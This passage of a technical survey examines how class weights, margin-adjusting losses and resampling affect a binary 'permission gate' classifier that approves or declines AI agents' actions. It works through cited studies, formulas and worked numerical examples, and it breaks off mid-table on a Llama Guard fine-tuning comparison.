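The assumption that fails most easily is that training runs long enough. Developers often fine-tune a language model for only a few passes over the data, as Canale did with an alert filter. BERT's answers still depended on the class weights after far more training than that, so a developer who fine-tunes a gate in the usual way should expect the weights to have an effect. A short run may also end before the gate has fitted its declines at all, and in that case the weights are useful for helping it fit them sooner.

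The stopping rule also affects how much of the effect of reweighting remains. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 without regularization. Between passes 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the growing parameters made the remaining mistakes more confident. A developer who stops when the held-out loss starts to rise will stop early and keep more of the effect of reweighting, while one who watches the error rate may continue for thousands of passes and lose it.

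The estimate of e^50 steps can be misleading because it assumes a fixed step size. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) divided each gradient by the current loss so that the steps didn't shrink as the loss approached zero. With a step size that decreased like 1/√t, the margin gap shrank like log t/√t instead of 1/log t. In the two-point example, this method reaches w = 50 in about 660 steps.

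Adam also compensates for small gradients, so reweighting may lose its effect sooner than it does under ordinary gradient descent. The boundary Adam converges to is less certain. Soudry and colleagues found that it didn't converge to the usual maximum-margin boundary. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) explains that Adam is biased toward a different kind of margin when each step uses the whole dataset, and that this bias can disappear with small batches. Most gates train on small batches, so the best evidence that reweighting loses its effect under Adam is still experimental.

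### Weight decay

Weight decay keeps the parameters finite, so the gate never reaches the limit in which class weights stop mattering. Suppose the training objective in the two-point example is the average loss plus (λ/2)w², with no penalty on the bias. Training then converges to a fixed w, and the boundary stops moving.

| λ | Final w, decline weight 1 | Final boundary, decline weight 1 | Final boundary, decline weight 99 |
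|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 9.9 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 4.5 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | −1.91 | 0 |

At 0.0005, a typical value, the unweighted boundary stays about halfway between the midpoint and the decline, no matter how long training lasts. At 0.05, the boundary lies beyond the decline, so the gate permits everything but still ranks the decline lowest, which is state (c). A weight of 99 permanently corrects both cases.

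A weight's effect now depends on the penalty strength λ, so a developer who changes λ for some other reason may also shift the balance between missed declines and false declines. Byrd and Lipton object to relying on weights and a penalty together because nobody has a principled way to choose the penalty that makes a given weight work as intended. Xu and colleagues add that a strong penalty also changes the margins, so restoring the weights' effect doesn't guarantee better results on new examples.

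### Overlapping classes

If no setting of the gate can classify every training example correctly, the weights determine how training balances some errors against others. The simplest case is identical commands with different labels. Xu and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, the weights determine a unique solution on the part of the data it can't separate. More training brings the gate closer to that solution, so the weights continue to have an effect.

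The same arithmetic applies when a developer combines two sources of labels. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) gives an example in which two datasets disagree about one kind of input. The first favors one label with a strength of 0.2, and the second favors the other with a strength of 0.3. The combined data favor the second dataset's label once that dataset has more than 40% of the total weight. For a gate, the first dataset might be a small set of expert labels and the second a large log of user approvals. Reducing the log's weight could then restore the expert verdict, provided the gate doesn't memorize individual labels.

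Many developers freeze a large model and train only a new last layer, which has far fewer parameters than the whole network. The training data may then no longer be separable. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this setup for two classes with normally distributed features and squared-error loss. Reweighting still works there, but the imbalance ratio is too small a weight. For n examples with d features each, where a share π of the examples is in the rare class, the weight that gives the two classes equal error is

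R + (R − 1) · δ/(2π − δ),

where R is the imbalance ratio and δ = d/n. The formula applies only when δ is less than 2π, so the last layer needs fewer features than twice the number of rare examples. For 10,000 requests with 300 declines, it gives these weights:

| Features in the last layer | Weight that equalizes the two error rates |
|---|---|
| Very few | 32 |
| 100 | 39 |
| 300 | 64 |
| 500 | 189 |
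| 600 or more | None |

With 600 or more features, the gate does worse on declines than on permits at every weight. Reweighting can therefore fail to balance the errors even when the examples far outnumber the features. A last layer with 4,000 features, a plausible number for a language model, would need more than 2,000 declines.

The exact numbers depend on the idealized features. Stromberg and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an image network with cross-entropy, using a face dataset where 21% of the examples were in the rare class. The best weight was again larger when there were fewer training examples, as the formula predicts. If a gate with a frozen model still misses too many declines at the balanced weight, a heavier weight is worth trying.

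### Losses with other tails

A loss with a polynomial tail, such as 1/m, shrinks much more slowly than e^(−m). Nacson and colleagues showed that gradient descent on such a loss doesn't converge to the maximum-margin boundary, because the influence of the more distant examples never becomes negligible.

In the two-point example, gradient descent changes the permits' score and the decline's score independently. With a loss of 1/m, each class's score m grows at a rate proportional to the class's total weight divided by m², so m³ grows in proportion to that weight multiplied by time. For N permits and a decline weight of r, the ratio of the permits' score to the decline's approaches (N/r)^(1/3), and the boundary settles at a fixed position. With 99 permits and an unweighted decline, that position is −0.64. A decline weight of 99 moves it to 0.

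A polynomial tail thus preserves the effects of both the weights and the imbalance. Without weights, the boundary stays at −0.64 indefinitely, whereas with an exponential tail it would slowly move towards 0. A developer who switches to a polynomial-tailed loss therefore also needs to weight the declines.

On an imbalanced two-class version of CIFAR-10, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) found that weights combined with a polynomial-tailed loss did significantly better than cross-entropy, even when the network fitted every training example. Raising the weights to a power, which exaggerates the difference between the classes, improved the results further. Early stopping helped both losses, but the polynomial-tailed loss still did better.

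Reweighting can lose its effect even when the loss has no exponential tail. Squared error sets a target for every score, and a sufficiently flexible model can hit all of them. Each example's error is then zero, so multiplying it by a class weight changes nothing. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves a version of this for very wide networks, where weighted and unweighted training from the same starting point give almost the same output for any new input. Another way to treat the classes differently is to adjust the scores inside the loss, and some of those adjustments do change the limit of training.

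### A detector with tempered weights

Weights can be too strong as well as too weak, which is the problem the theory describes. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, trained a detector to sort simulated user sessions on a language-model service into benign use and eight kinds of attack. More than 98% of the training sessions were labeled benign. The detector is a set of decision trees, so the theorem about gradient descent doesn't apply to it directly, but Lee's reasons for moderating the weights also apply to a gate.

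Lee began with inverse-frequency weights, which give every class the same total weight. One session of the rarest attack would then count as much as about 1,400 benign sessions, so a few examples could dominate each update and make training unstable. The labels were also unreliable. They marked only 1.5% of the training sessions as attacks when the true share was 2.8%, and some of the marked sessions were mislabeled. A very heavy weight would encourage the detector to memorize those errors. Because each benign session would count for so little, the detector might also flag any unusual but harmless behavior.

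Lee moderated the weights by raising the benign weight to match the heaviest attack weight, then taking the square root of every weight. The table gives an example for three of the nine classes, based on a million sessions.

| Class | Sessions | Inverse frequency | Benign weight raised | Square root as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 700 | 159 | 159 | 12.6 |
| Bot farm | 4,100 | 27 | 27 | 5.2 |
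| Benign | 985,000 | 0.11 | 159 | 12.6 |

These final weights no longer correct the imbalance between benign sessions and attacks. Attacks make up 1.5% of the sessions but only about 0.9% of the total weight, because no attack session counts for more than a benign one. The weights still correct the imbalance among attack types, which helps the detector tell rare attacks from common ones. In a gate with only two classes, raising the permit weight in the same way would make the two weights equal and cancel the reweighting.

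The square root is the part a permission gate could use, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that earlier studies also found it a robust choice. At an imbalance ratio of 32, it reduces the weight on each decline from 32 to about 5.7, so a few mislabeled declines have less influence. But it removes only half of the score shift that the imbalance causes. In the earlier example of careless reviewers, full balanced weights gave dangerous actions a score of −1.63. Square-root weights would leave them at about +0.11, so the gate would still permit them.

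## Giving the decline class a larger margin

On separable data, long training moves a linear gate towards the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves roughly equal margins on both sides. Class weights don't change which boundary the gate approaches. Equal margins are a poor choice when there are few declines, because the known decline nearest the boundary doesn't reliably show how far bad actions extend.

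Suppose a gate has one feature. Acceptable actions average +4 on it, bad actions average −4, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a sample of 9,700 permits and 300 declines, the lowest permit will typically be near 0.2 and the highest decline near −1.1. A boundary midway between them would be at about −0.5, even though the two classes are mirror images and a boundary at 0 would treat them alike. Bad actions are as likely to fall close to 0 as acceptable ones, but a sample of 300 contains fewer of these extreme cases. A boundary at 0 would give the declines a margin of 1.1 and the permits a margin of 0.2.

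### How overfitting cuts off the training scores

The problem gets worse with thousands of features because the gate can also fit noise. Lyu and colleagues worked out the effect for two classes that follow bell curves with the same spread in every direction. The class averages are 2μ standard deviations apart, so μ measures the strength of the signal.

Scale the scores so that the weights have length 1, and count a score as positive when it has the correct sign. Let A be a class's average score on new examples, κ the margin, and G a random number from a standard bell curve. A new example then scores A + G, while a training example of the same class scores

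max(κ, A + G).

The test scores follow a bell curve. The training scores follow the same curve above the margin κ, but a training example that would otherwise have scored below κ, perhaps on the wrong side of the boundary, ends up exactly at κ. These examples form a spike there.

The gate lifts low-scoring examples by using combinations of features that happen to suit them but have no bearing on new examples. With n examples and d features, the average squared lift can't exceed (1 − ρ²)d/n, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the learned direction matches the true one. This limit applies to both classes together. Lifting most of the declines adds little to the average because there are few of them, while lifting the permits adds a lot. The margin is therefore widest when the boundary is close to the declines and the gate lifts many of them over it.

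Lyu and colleagues' main simulation has 10,000 examples, 4,000 features, a rare class that makes up 15% of the examples, and a μ of 1.75. The figures below come from solving their equations for this case, with declines as the rare class.

| | Declines | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on new examples | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Training examples lifted to the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Error on training examples | 0% | 0% |
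| Error on new examples | 25% | 3% |

This is state (b), in which a gate fits its training declines but misses new ones. Overfitting alone causes the gap between the classes, because both classes are equally spread out and every label is correct.

The same shape appeared in real data. Lyu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 768 features from a frozen BERT for each of 6,377 film reviews, about 128 of which were in the rare class. Two cut-off bell curves fitted the training scores well. Image features and gene-activity data gave similar results. Many developers also build gates by training a linear classifier on a frozen model, though telling good reviews from bad ones is probably easier than recognizing a dangerous action.

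A developer can look for the spike in the scores of the training declines. If a large share of them have almost the same score, just on the correct side of the boundary, many similar new actions will probably fall on the wrong side. When the data aren't separable, the theory predicts a smoother distortion instead of a spike, and the distortion fades as examples come to outnumber features.

### How much larger the margin should be

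Let the margin ratio be the declines' margin divided by the permits' margin. The ratio with the lowest balanced error has a simple form, which Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, derived for similar data. Start from the equal-margin boundary and let A_P and A_D be the average scores of new permits and new declines. Moving the boundary by (A_P − A_D)/2 puts it halfway between the class averages, which makes the two error rates equal. The declines' margin grows by that amount and the permits' margin shrinks by it, so the ratio is

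(2κ + A_P − A_D) / (2κ − A_P + A_D).

In the simulation, κ is 0.94 and the boundary has to move by 0.60, so the margins become 1.54 and 0.35, a ratio of 4.4. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives the same ratio. The table shows the formula's results for other settings, all with 10,000 examples.

| Rare class | Features | μ | Best ratio | Error with equal margins, declines / permits | Error at the best ratio, both classes |
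|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4,000 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 15% / 6% | 10% |
| 15% | 4,000 | 1.75 | 4.4 | 25% / 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1.75 | 20 | 54% / 1% | 12% |
| 15% | 8,000 | 1.75 | 3.3 | 33% / 3% | 12% |
| 15% | 4,000 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 7% / 1% | 2% |

The best ratio rises steeply as declines become rarer and falls as the signal gets stronger. Doubling the number of features makes the errors worse but lowers the best ratio here, because it also widens the gap in which the boundary can move. In Kini and colleagues' examples, the best ratio rose with the number of features when the signal was strong and fell when it was weak.

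Lyu and colleagues suggest as a rough rule that the ratio grows like the square root of 1/π, where π is the rare class's share of the data. If the ratio equaled that square root, it would be 1.8, 2.6 and 4.5 for the first three rows, which is too low for all three and far too low for the third. At 3%, the share of rejected prompts in Claude Code, the equations have no positive solution for this signal and number of features. To treat the classes alike, the boundary would have to move past the nearest permits and misclassify some of them.

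For very rare classes, Lyu and colleagues give a separate result that depends on the number of features per rare example:

| Features per decline | Effect of the margin ratio |
|---|---|
| Well below μ² | Equal margins already work |
| Between μ² and μ⁴ | Equal margins miss nearly all new declines, and a suitable ratio catches nearly all of them |
| Well above μ⁴ | No ratio does better than guessing |

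The result holds as the number of features goes to infinity, and it gives the cut-offs only to an order of magnitude. With a μ of 3, the middle range runs from about 9 to 81 features per decline. A gate with 4,000 features and 300 declines is inside that range, at about 13. With 40 declines it would be above the range, at 100, and collecting more declines would probably help more than any change to the margins.

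### The vector-scaling loss

Several losses aim to give the rare class more room. Kini and colleagues combined them in what they call the vector-scaling loss. For an example with a score of m in the correct direction, it is

ω log(1 + e^(ι − Δm)).

Each class has its own values of ω, ι and Δ. The weight ω multiplies the whole loss. The additive term ι raises the score an example needs for its loss to be small. The multiplicative term Δ shrinks the score inside the loss, so if Δ is 1/3, a decline needs a score of −15 to get the loss that −5 would give it if Δ were 1.

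The table shows where the existing losses fit, using their standard settings for a gate with 3% declines. LDAM stands for label-distribution-aware margin loss. The developer chooses the exponent in the class-dependent temperature loss, which is 0.3 here.

| Loss | ω, decline / permit | ι, decline / permit | Δ, decline / permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 32 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
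| LDAM | 1 / 1 | 2.4 / 1.0 | 1 / 1 |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 1 / 1 | 3.5 / −3.5 | 1 / 1 |
| Class-dependent temperature | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.35 / 1 |

LDAM's name suggests that it sets the margin, but in this form it changes only the additive term, and an additive term turns into a weight as training goes on. When Δm is much larger than ι,

ω log(1 + e^(ι − Δm)) ≈ ωe^ι · e^(−Δm).

The additive term now only multiplies the loss by e^ι, so on separable data its effect fades just as a class weight's does. Late in training, LDAM's settings for this gate give each decline 4 times the effective weight of a permit, and the logit-adjusted settings give it about 1,000 times the weight.

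Rewriting the logit-adjusted loss also shows that its effect fades. With these settings, it equals ordinary cross-entropy applied to s + 3.5, where s is the gate's score. Training therefore produces an ordinary gate with every score lowered by 3.5, a shift that matters less as the scores grow. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) uses this equivalence to prove that gradient descent on the logit-adjusted loss still converges to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier.

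### Why the multiplicative term lasts

Multiplicative terms do change the limit. Late in training, each example's loss is roughly proportional to e^(−Δm), so the examples with the smallest Δm have the most influence. Training keeps raising Δm for those examples, which tends to equalize it between the nearest permit and the nearest decline. If Δ is 1 for permits and 1/3 for declines, the nearest decline needs a score three times the nearest permit's.

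The exact limit is a cost-sensitive support vector machine, which uses the shortest parameter vector that scores every permit at least 1 and every decline at most −δ. Here δ is the ratio of the decline margin to the permit margin. When δ = 1, this is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier.

Kini and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers linear classifiers on separable data. It takes the parameters that minimize the vector-scaling loss among all those up to a certain length. As the permitted length grows, their direction approaches that of the cost-sensitive machine with

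δ = Δ_P/Δ_D,

where Δ_P is the factor for permits and Δ_D the factor for declines. The values of ω and ι make no difference. A companion theorem shows that gradient descent with very small steps reaches the same limit when the loss is exponential.

The earlier two-point example had a permit at +1, a decline at −1 and a score of wx + b. With factors of 1 and 1/3, the machine's constraints are w + b ≥ 1 and −w + b ≤ −3. The shortest solution is w = 2 and b = −1, which puts the boundary at +0.5 and gives the decline a margin of 1.5 and the permit a margin of 0.5. More training brings the boundary closer to +0.5. The finished gate declines a new bad action at +0.3, which the ordinary maximum-margin gate would permit.

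In this example the margins have exactly the ratio δ. They may not in other datasets if training also favors a small bias.

*Balancing the Scales* (2025) objects that multiplying the scores amounts to an older technique, rescaling the feature vectors. For a linear gate without a bias, a Δ of 1/3 has the same effect as shrinking the feature vector of every training decline to a third of its length. This makes the method less novel, but it still works. The boundary moves because the scaling applies only during training. A new request's label is unknown, so the gate scores its features at full length.

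### Harm to declines early in training

Multiplicative terms can weaken the influence of declines at the start of training. When every score is zero and there is no additive term, each example's gradient is scaled by ωΔ/2. Setting Δ to 1/3 for the declines therefore has the same initial effect as giving them a class weight of 1/3, which is the opposite of what a gate with few declines needs. A positive additive term ι can compensate by increasing the initial gradient.

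The two-point example shows both effects if it has 99 permits at +1 and one decline at −1. The table gives the boundary's position under gradient descent with very small steps and an exponential loss. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and the additive term for the decline is log 99, about 4.6.

| Training time | No adjustment | Δ of 1/3 for the decline | Δ of 1/3 and additive term |
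|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.66 | −0.80 | +0.28 |
| 10 | −0.43 | −0.37 | +0.36 |
| 100 | −0.30 | −0.02 | +0.40 |
| 1,000 | −0.23 | +0.14 | +0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | +0.32 | +0.45 |
| Limit | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

Until a time of about 6, the multiplicative term alone leaves the boundary closer to the decline than no adjustment would. Even at a time of a million, the boundary has moved only part of the way to its limit. The additive term doesn't change the limit, but it puts the boundary on the right side of zero almost immediately.

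In this example the decline is on the correct side from the first step. But when a gate's requests share a large common component, permits also push up the scores of the declines. A small Δ could then keep the gate longer in state (a), where it permits even its training declines. A developer who adds only a multiplicative term to a short fine-tuning run might end up with a more permissive gate than before.

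### What the experiments found

Kini and colleagues tested the theorem on 100 simulated examples, each with 300 features, with 10% in the rare class. They trained linear classifiers on the first 5 features, then on more and more of them, and averaged over 25 runs. The data became separable at about 45 features. With more features than that, the multiplicative loss matched the cost-sensitive machine and had a lower balanced error than the additive losses, which matched the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. With fewer, the additive losses did better.

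The gain came from fewer errors on the rare class, but errors on the common class increased. Because the common class was nine times larger, the multiplicative loss produced a higher overall error rate than the additive one.

In a smaller simulation with 30 examples and 50 features, additive terms and class weights gave better balanced error early in training, but multiplicative terms did better later. The combined loss fitted the training data sooner than the multiplicative loss and reached a low balanced error in far fewer steps.

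The results for neural networks were less clear. Kini and colleagues trained ResNet-32 on two imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10. In the "long-tailed" version, class sizes decreased gradually, and the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. In the "step" version, half the classes were 100 times smaller than the rest. The test set was balanced.

| Loss | Accuracy, long-tailed | Accuracy, step |
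|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| LDAM | 73.4% | 66.6% |
| Class-dependent temperature | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Vector-scaling loss | 80.8% | 79.1% |

The additive logit-adjusted loss beat the multiplicative one on both, the reverse of what the theorem predicts for the limit, probably because training stopped too early for the limit to matter. On the long-tailed data, the network with one multiplicative setting had reached only about 93% training accuracy after 200 passes, and including an additive term raised that to about 97%. After 300 passes, balanced accuracy was nearly the same with and without the additive term.

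The table's comparison also favors the vector-scaling loss, because Kini and colleagues chose the settings on the same balanced images they used for the final scores. This loss includes the additive and multiplicative losses as special cases, so a search over its settings should do at least as well as either. Its advantage over the additive loss is under one percentage point.

Weight decay also favors additive terms. When Kini and colleagues added weight decay in another simulation, the gate's parameters stopped growing. Its balanced error matched that of a gate trained without weight decay and stopped when its parameters reached the same length. If the parameters stop growing before the gate has fitted all its training data, additive terms can be the better choice. Developers usually fine-tune gates briefly and with some weight decay, so the additive term may matter more for most gates than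 the theorem suggests.

### Newer tests on larger models

Few recent studies seem to test this directly on fine-tuned language models. The closest comparison, *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), uses models pretrained on gene activity in individual cells. It compared six losses in nine settings and measured recall and precision on the rare classes. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct, so low precision on declines would mean that many of a gate's declines were false.

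Compared with cross-entropy, a class-balanced loss raised rare-class recall by 5.4 percentage points and precision by 3.1. LDAM raised them by 4.0 and 2.6. Logit adjustment improved recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of the six methods. The paper attributes this to logit adjustment shifting the decision threshold while doing little to improve how well the model separates the classes.

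That explanation fits the theory, but LDAM also uses an additive term and didn't have the same problem, possibly because its term is smaller. In the gate with 3% declines, logit adjustment amounts to a far heavier late weight than LDAM does. These models also have many classes, so the result may not carry over to a gate with two.

Another approach is to stop the scores from growing, so that an additive term keeps its effect. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (Hwang, Hur and Kim, 2026) trains image classifiers whose output weights have fixed lengths and directions, and penalizes large features. It also subtracts a margin from the correct class's score. As in LDAM, the margin is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples in the class. Because the output weights are fixed, the margin represents a constant distance for each class, whereas in an ordinary network that distance changes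 with the weights.

For a gate with 9,700 permits and 300 declines, the rule makes the margin for declines 2.4 times the margin for permits. The square-root rule would make it 5.7 times. Hwang and colleagues describe the exponent as a design choice, not a result of their theory.

Their method had the best overall accuracy on four long-tailed image benchmarks. In the main results, the method also used a logit adjustment after training and a new component that selects which features to use for each image, so those results don't show how much the margins contributed.

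### Costs and limits for a permission gate

Lyu et al. and Kini et al. both proved that, for a linear classifier with a free bias, changing the margin ratio changes only the bias. The weights stay the same, so the gate ranks requests exactly as before. A developer could get the same verdicts by training an ordinary maximum-margin gate and moving its threshold. In the simulation, both classes still have a 10% error rate at the best ratio. Lowering both error rates would require a better ranking, which takes more data or better features.

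In a deep network the loss also shapes the features, so a larger margin could improve the ranking. The theory doesn't cover this because it assumes fixed features. A flexible network might instead meet the larger margin by giving its training declines more extreme features, without increasing the margin for declines it hasn't seen. The image results suggest that adjusting the loss helps, but they compare verdicts rather than rankings.

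Lower balanced error can also mean many more false declines. Suppose a gate with the simulation's error rates receives 10,000 requests and should decline 300 of them.

| | Bad actions permitted | Acceptable actions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Equal margins | 75 | 303 |
| Best ratio for balanced error | 31 | 996 |

The larger margin stops 44 more bad actions and wrongly declines about 690 more acceptable ones, or about 16 for each additional bad action it stops. That could be worthwhile if a false decline only causes a retry. But if each one interrupts a person, users might turn the gate off. A developer should choose the ratio by weighing the harm from each kind of error, and the result may be well below the ratio that balances the two error rates. But in some of Kini and colleagues' simulations with a rare class of 5%, a moderate increase in the ratio also lowered the overall error rate.

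Choosing the ratio requires declines that the gate didn't train on. Kini and colleagues suggest a balanced validation set, which can be small because there is only one number to tune. But if a developer sets aside 60 declines and the gate catches 80% of them, its true recall could be from about 70% to 90%, so several quite different ratios would look equally good.

Kini and colleagues also propose estimating the ratio from the class averages in the training data, so that no declines have to be held out. But overfitting distorts these averages because it raises some training examples to the margin, and it does this to a larger share of the declines than of the other class. In the simulation with 15% declines, the estimated ratio would be 2.3 instead of 4.4, and the gate would still miss about 15% of new declines, compared with 10% at the best ratio.

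Mislabeled examples are a more serious problem. A maximum-margin classifier is determined by the examples nearest the boundary, and a harmless action that a reviewer declined by mistake is likely to be one of them. A larger decline margin then pushes the boundary further into the acceptable actions to accommodate a wrong label. If a gate memorized the decline labels in the earlier example of careless reviewers, most of the declines given the larger margin would be mistakes, so a developer should check the declines before increasing their margin.

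## Copying, discarding and generating examples

A developer can change the training data instead of the loss. "Rebalancing" can mean copying declines, discarding permits, generating synthetic declines, or collecting new declines. All four bring the classes closer to equal size, but only some change the boundary that long training approaches.

### Copying declines

Copying each decline r times gives the same total loss as weighting it by r, and so the same average gradient. Drawing every batch half from the declines and half from the permits has the same effect without storing the copies. *Restoring balance* (Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues, 2024) notes that copying a class until it matches the other is theoretically equivalent to weighting each class by the inverse of its size. On separable data, copying therefore has the same limit as reweighting.

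Reweighting and resampling can take different paths to that limit. Suppose a gate trains on one example at a time and 3% of the examples are declines. With balanced weights, a decline comes up about once in 33 steps and moves the parameters about 17 times as far as it would under balanced sampling, where a decline comes up about every second step. One long step can overshoot, while many short steps are safer because each uses an updated gradient, and the push from a decline weakens as the gate learns it. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, attribute the advantage of resampling to this kind of difference in stability and noise. They observed that advantage in regression, classification and a reinforcement-learning task.

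Copying also makes the gate train on each decline many times. With 9,700 permits and 300 declines, one pass over the permits in balanced batches includes each decline about 32 times. Three passes of fine-tuning include each one almost 100 times, enough for a large model to memorize the declines, including the mislabeled ones. The developer should also set aside the held-out declines before copying. Otherwise, copies of the same decline can land in both the training and test sets and inflate the measured recall.

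As with reweighting, copying examples can still help in training runs of realistic length. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) tested copying on handwritten digits with an imbalance of 1,000 to 1. Results improved with every reduction in the imbalance and were always best when the classes were made equal in size.

### Discarding permits

Discarding permits can move the limit itself by removing the permits nearest the boundary. In the earlier one-feature example, with the classes centered on +4 and −4, a boundary at 0 treats both classes alike. The table gives typical boundary positions after long training.

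| Training data | Nearest decline | Nearest permit | Boundary | Bad actions permitted, per million | Acceptable actions declined, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,700 permits, 300 declines | −1.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 233 | 3 |
| Each decline copied 32 times | −1.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 233 | 3 |
| 300 permits kept at random | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

Copied declines sit at the same points as the originals, so the decline nearest the permits stays where it was. Discarding permits works because the permit nearest the declines has only a 3% chance of being kept.

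Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, proved that this happens for linear maximum-margin classifiers on separable data, when both classes have the same symmetric shape and that shape has tails, as a bell curve does. For bell curves, the boundary is off by roughly

ln R / (2√(2 ln n))

standard deviations, where R is the imbalance ratio and n the number of rare examples. For this example the formula gives 0.51.

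If the classes have hard edges instead of tails, discarding gains nothing. Suppose acceptable actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and bad actions from −1 to 0. The permit closest to 0, out of 9,700, will be at about 0.0001, and the closest decline, out of 300, at about −0.003, so the boundary is already almost exactly at 0. The proof for many features also makes stronger assumptions. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' two-feature case, the number of rare examples is the logarithm of the number of common ones, which would mean about 9 declines for 9,700 permits.

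Their experiments concern rare groups within each class. In one set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and a network does worst on the exceptions. Retraining its last layer on equal numbers from each group raised accuracy on the worst group from 63% to 88%. In a task of recognizing blond hair in celebrity faces, accuracy on the worst group rose from 36% to 83%, while overall accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. A permission gate could have a similar problem with an unusual kind of acceptable action, but the developer would need to know the groups to balance them.

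### What the discarded permits were worth

Discarding puts the boundary in a better place but leaves less data for learning which features matter. Kini and colleagues show that a maximum-margin classifier trained after discarding behaves like one trained on a balanced dataset with a higher ratio of features to examples. If the rare class makes up a share π of the data, the ratio rises by a factor of 1/(2π), which is about 17 when declines are 3% of the data.

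The table shows this for the earlier simulation, with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a signal strength of 1.75. In the middle column, the developer keeps every example and then places the boundary where the two error rates are equal.

| Share of declines | All data, equal margins: error on declines / permits | All data, best boundary: error on both | Permits discarded to match: error on both |
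|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% / 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 25% / 3% | 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 54% / 1% | 12% | 15% |
| 3% | 74% / 0.3% | 14% | 18% |

Discarding majority-class examples is far better than doing nothing for classifying declines correctly, but worse than keeping all the data and moving the decision boundary. Its disadvantage grows as declines become rarer, because balancing the classes then means discarding more of the data.

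Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, reach a conclusion that sounds more favorable. They consider every possible learning method and ask how well it can do in the worst case, on a test with equal numbers from each class. They assume only that the likelihood of each feature value changes gradually within a class. No method can then guarantee an excess error, compared with the best possible classifier, below

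1 / (600 n^(1/3)),

where n is the number of rare examples. The number of common examples doesn't appear. Even with unlimited permits, a gate that has seen few declines can't tell whether a given kind of action is more common among declines or among permits.

A simple method matches this rate. It discards common examples until the classes are equal, divides the range of the feature into about n^(1/3) bins, and gives each bin the label that is more common there. Discarding is "optimal" in that no method improves on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case, but that factor can still be the difference between 14% and 18%. A gate built on a pretrained model can also use more structure than gradual change, and the proof does not rule out better results from methods that do so. In published results that Chatterji and colleagues collected, discarding trailed the best method by about 3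 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100, both with an imbalance of 10 to 1.

### How far to rebalance

A developer can also combine copying and discarding. With 9,700 permits and 300 declines, for example, copying each decline about 17 times and discarding 4,700 permits gives about 5,000 of each. Loffredo and colleagues calculated the balanced accuracy of such mixtures for linear classifiers, assuming many features and two classes with the same spread. Among the ways to reach equal numbers, a mixture did best under severe imbalance and copying alone did best under milder imbalance, while discarding alone was never best.

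In Loffredo and colleagues' model, copies can have a lasting effect because the classifier's weights have a fixed length, so some training examples may never reach the required margin and continue to contribute to the loss. They also found that a larger required margin improves results at exact balance but makes the classifier more sensitive to any departure from it.

Other researchers dispute that equal numbers of rare and common examples are the right target. In *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection* (2025), Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues solved a model of learning to detect rare events and found that the best training proportion is generally not 50%. It depends on how rare the events really are, how much data there is and how noisy the training is. In the *Partial Resampling of Imbalanced Data* (2022) experiments, the best results often came at 0.7 to 0.8 rare examples for each common one,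 and this ratio tended to be lower for larger datasets. The original imbalance was almost no help in predicting the best ratio. These results conflict with the digit experiments, where copying examples until the classes were equal in size always worked best.

The choice may also depend on the computation required. In *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models*, Chen, Blanchet and colleagues (2024) derive a discarding rate that balances statistical accuracy against computation, which matters when a log has hundreds of millions of permits. For most gates, the practical course is to try several ratios and compare them on held-out data. Any ratio other than the natural one distorts the gate's probabilities, so the developer has to correct them before using them to set a threshold.

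### Guards trained on rebalanced data

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, made one of the few direct comparisons on a language-model guard. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter text moderator, to recognize unsafe prompts written in Taiwan. Their main training set kept a natural proportion of 7.2% unsafe prompts, and they also trained versions on balanced data. The last column of the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds and measures how well the guard ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones.

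| Training data | Examples | Precision | Decline recall | False-decline rate | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama Guard 3) | – | 84.3% | 56.4% | 2.6% | 0.654 |
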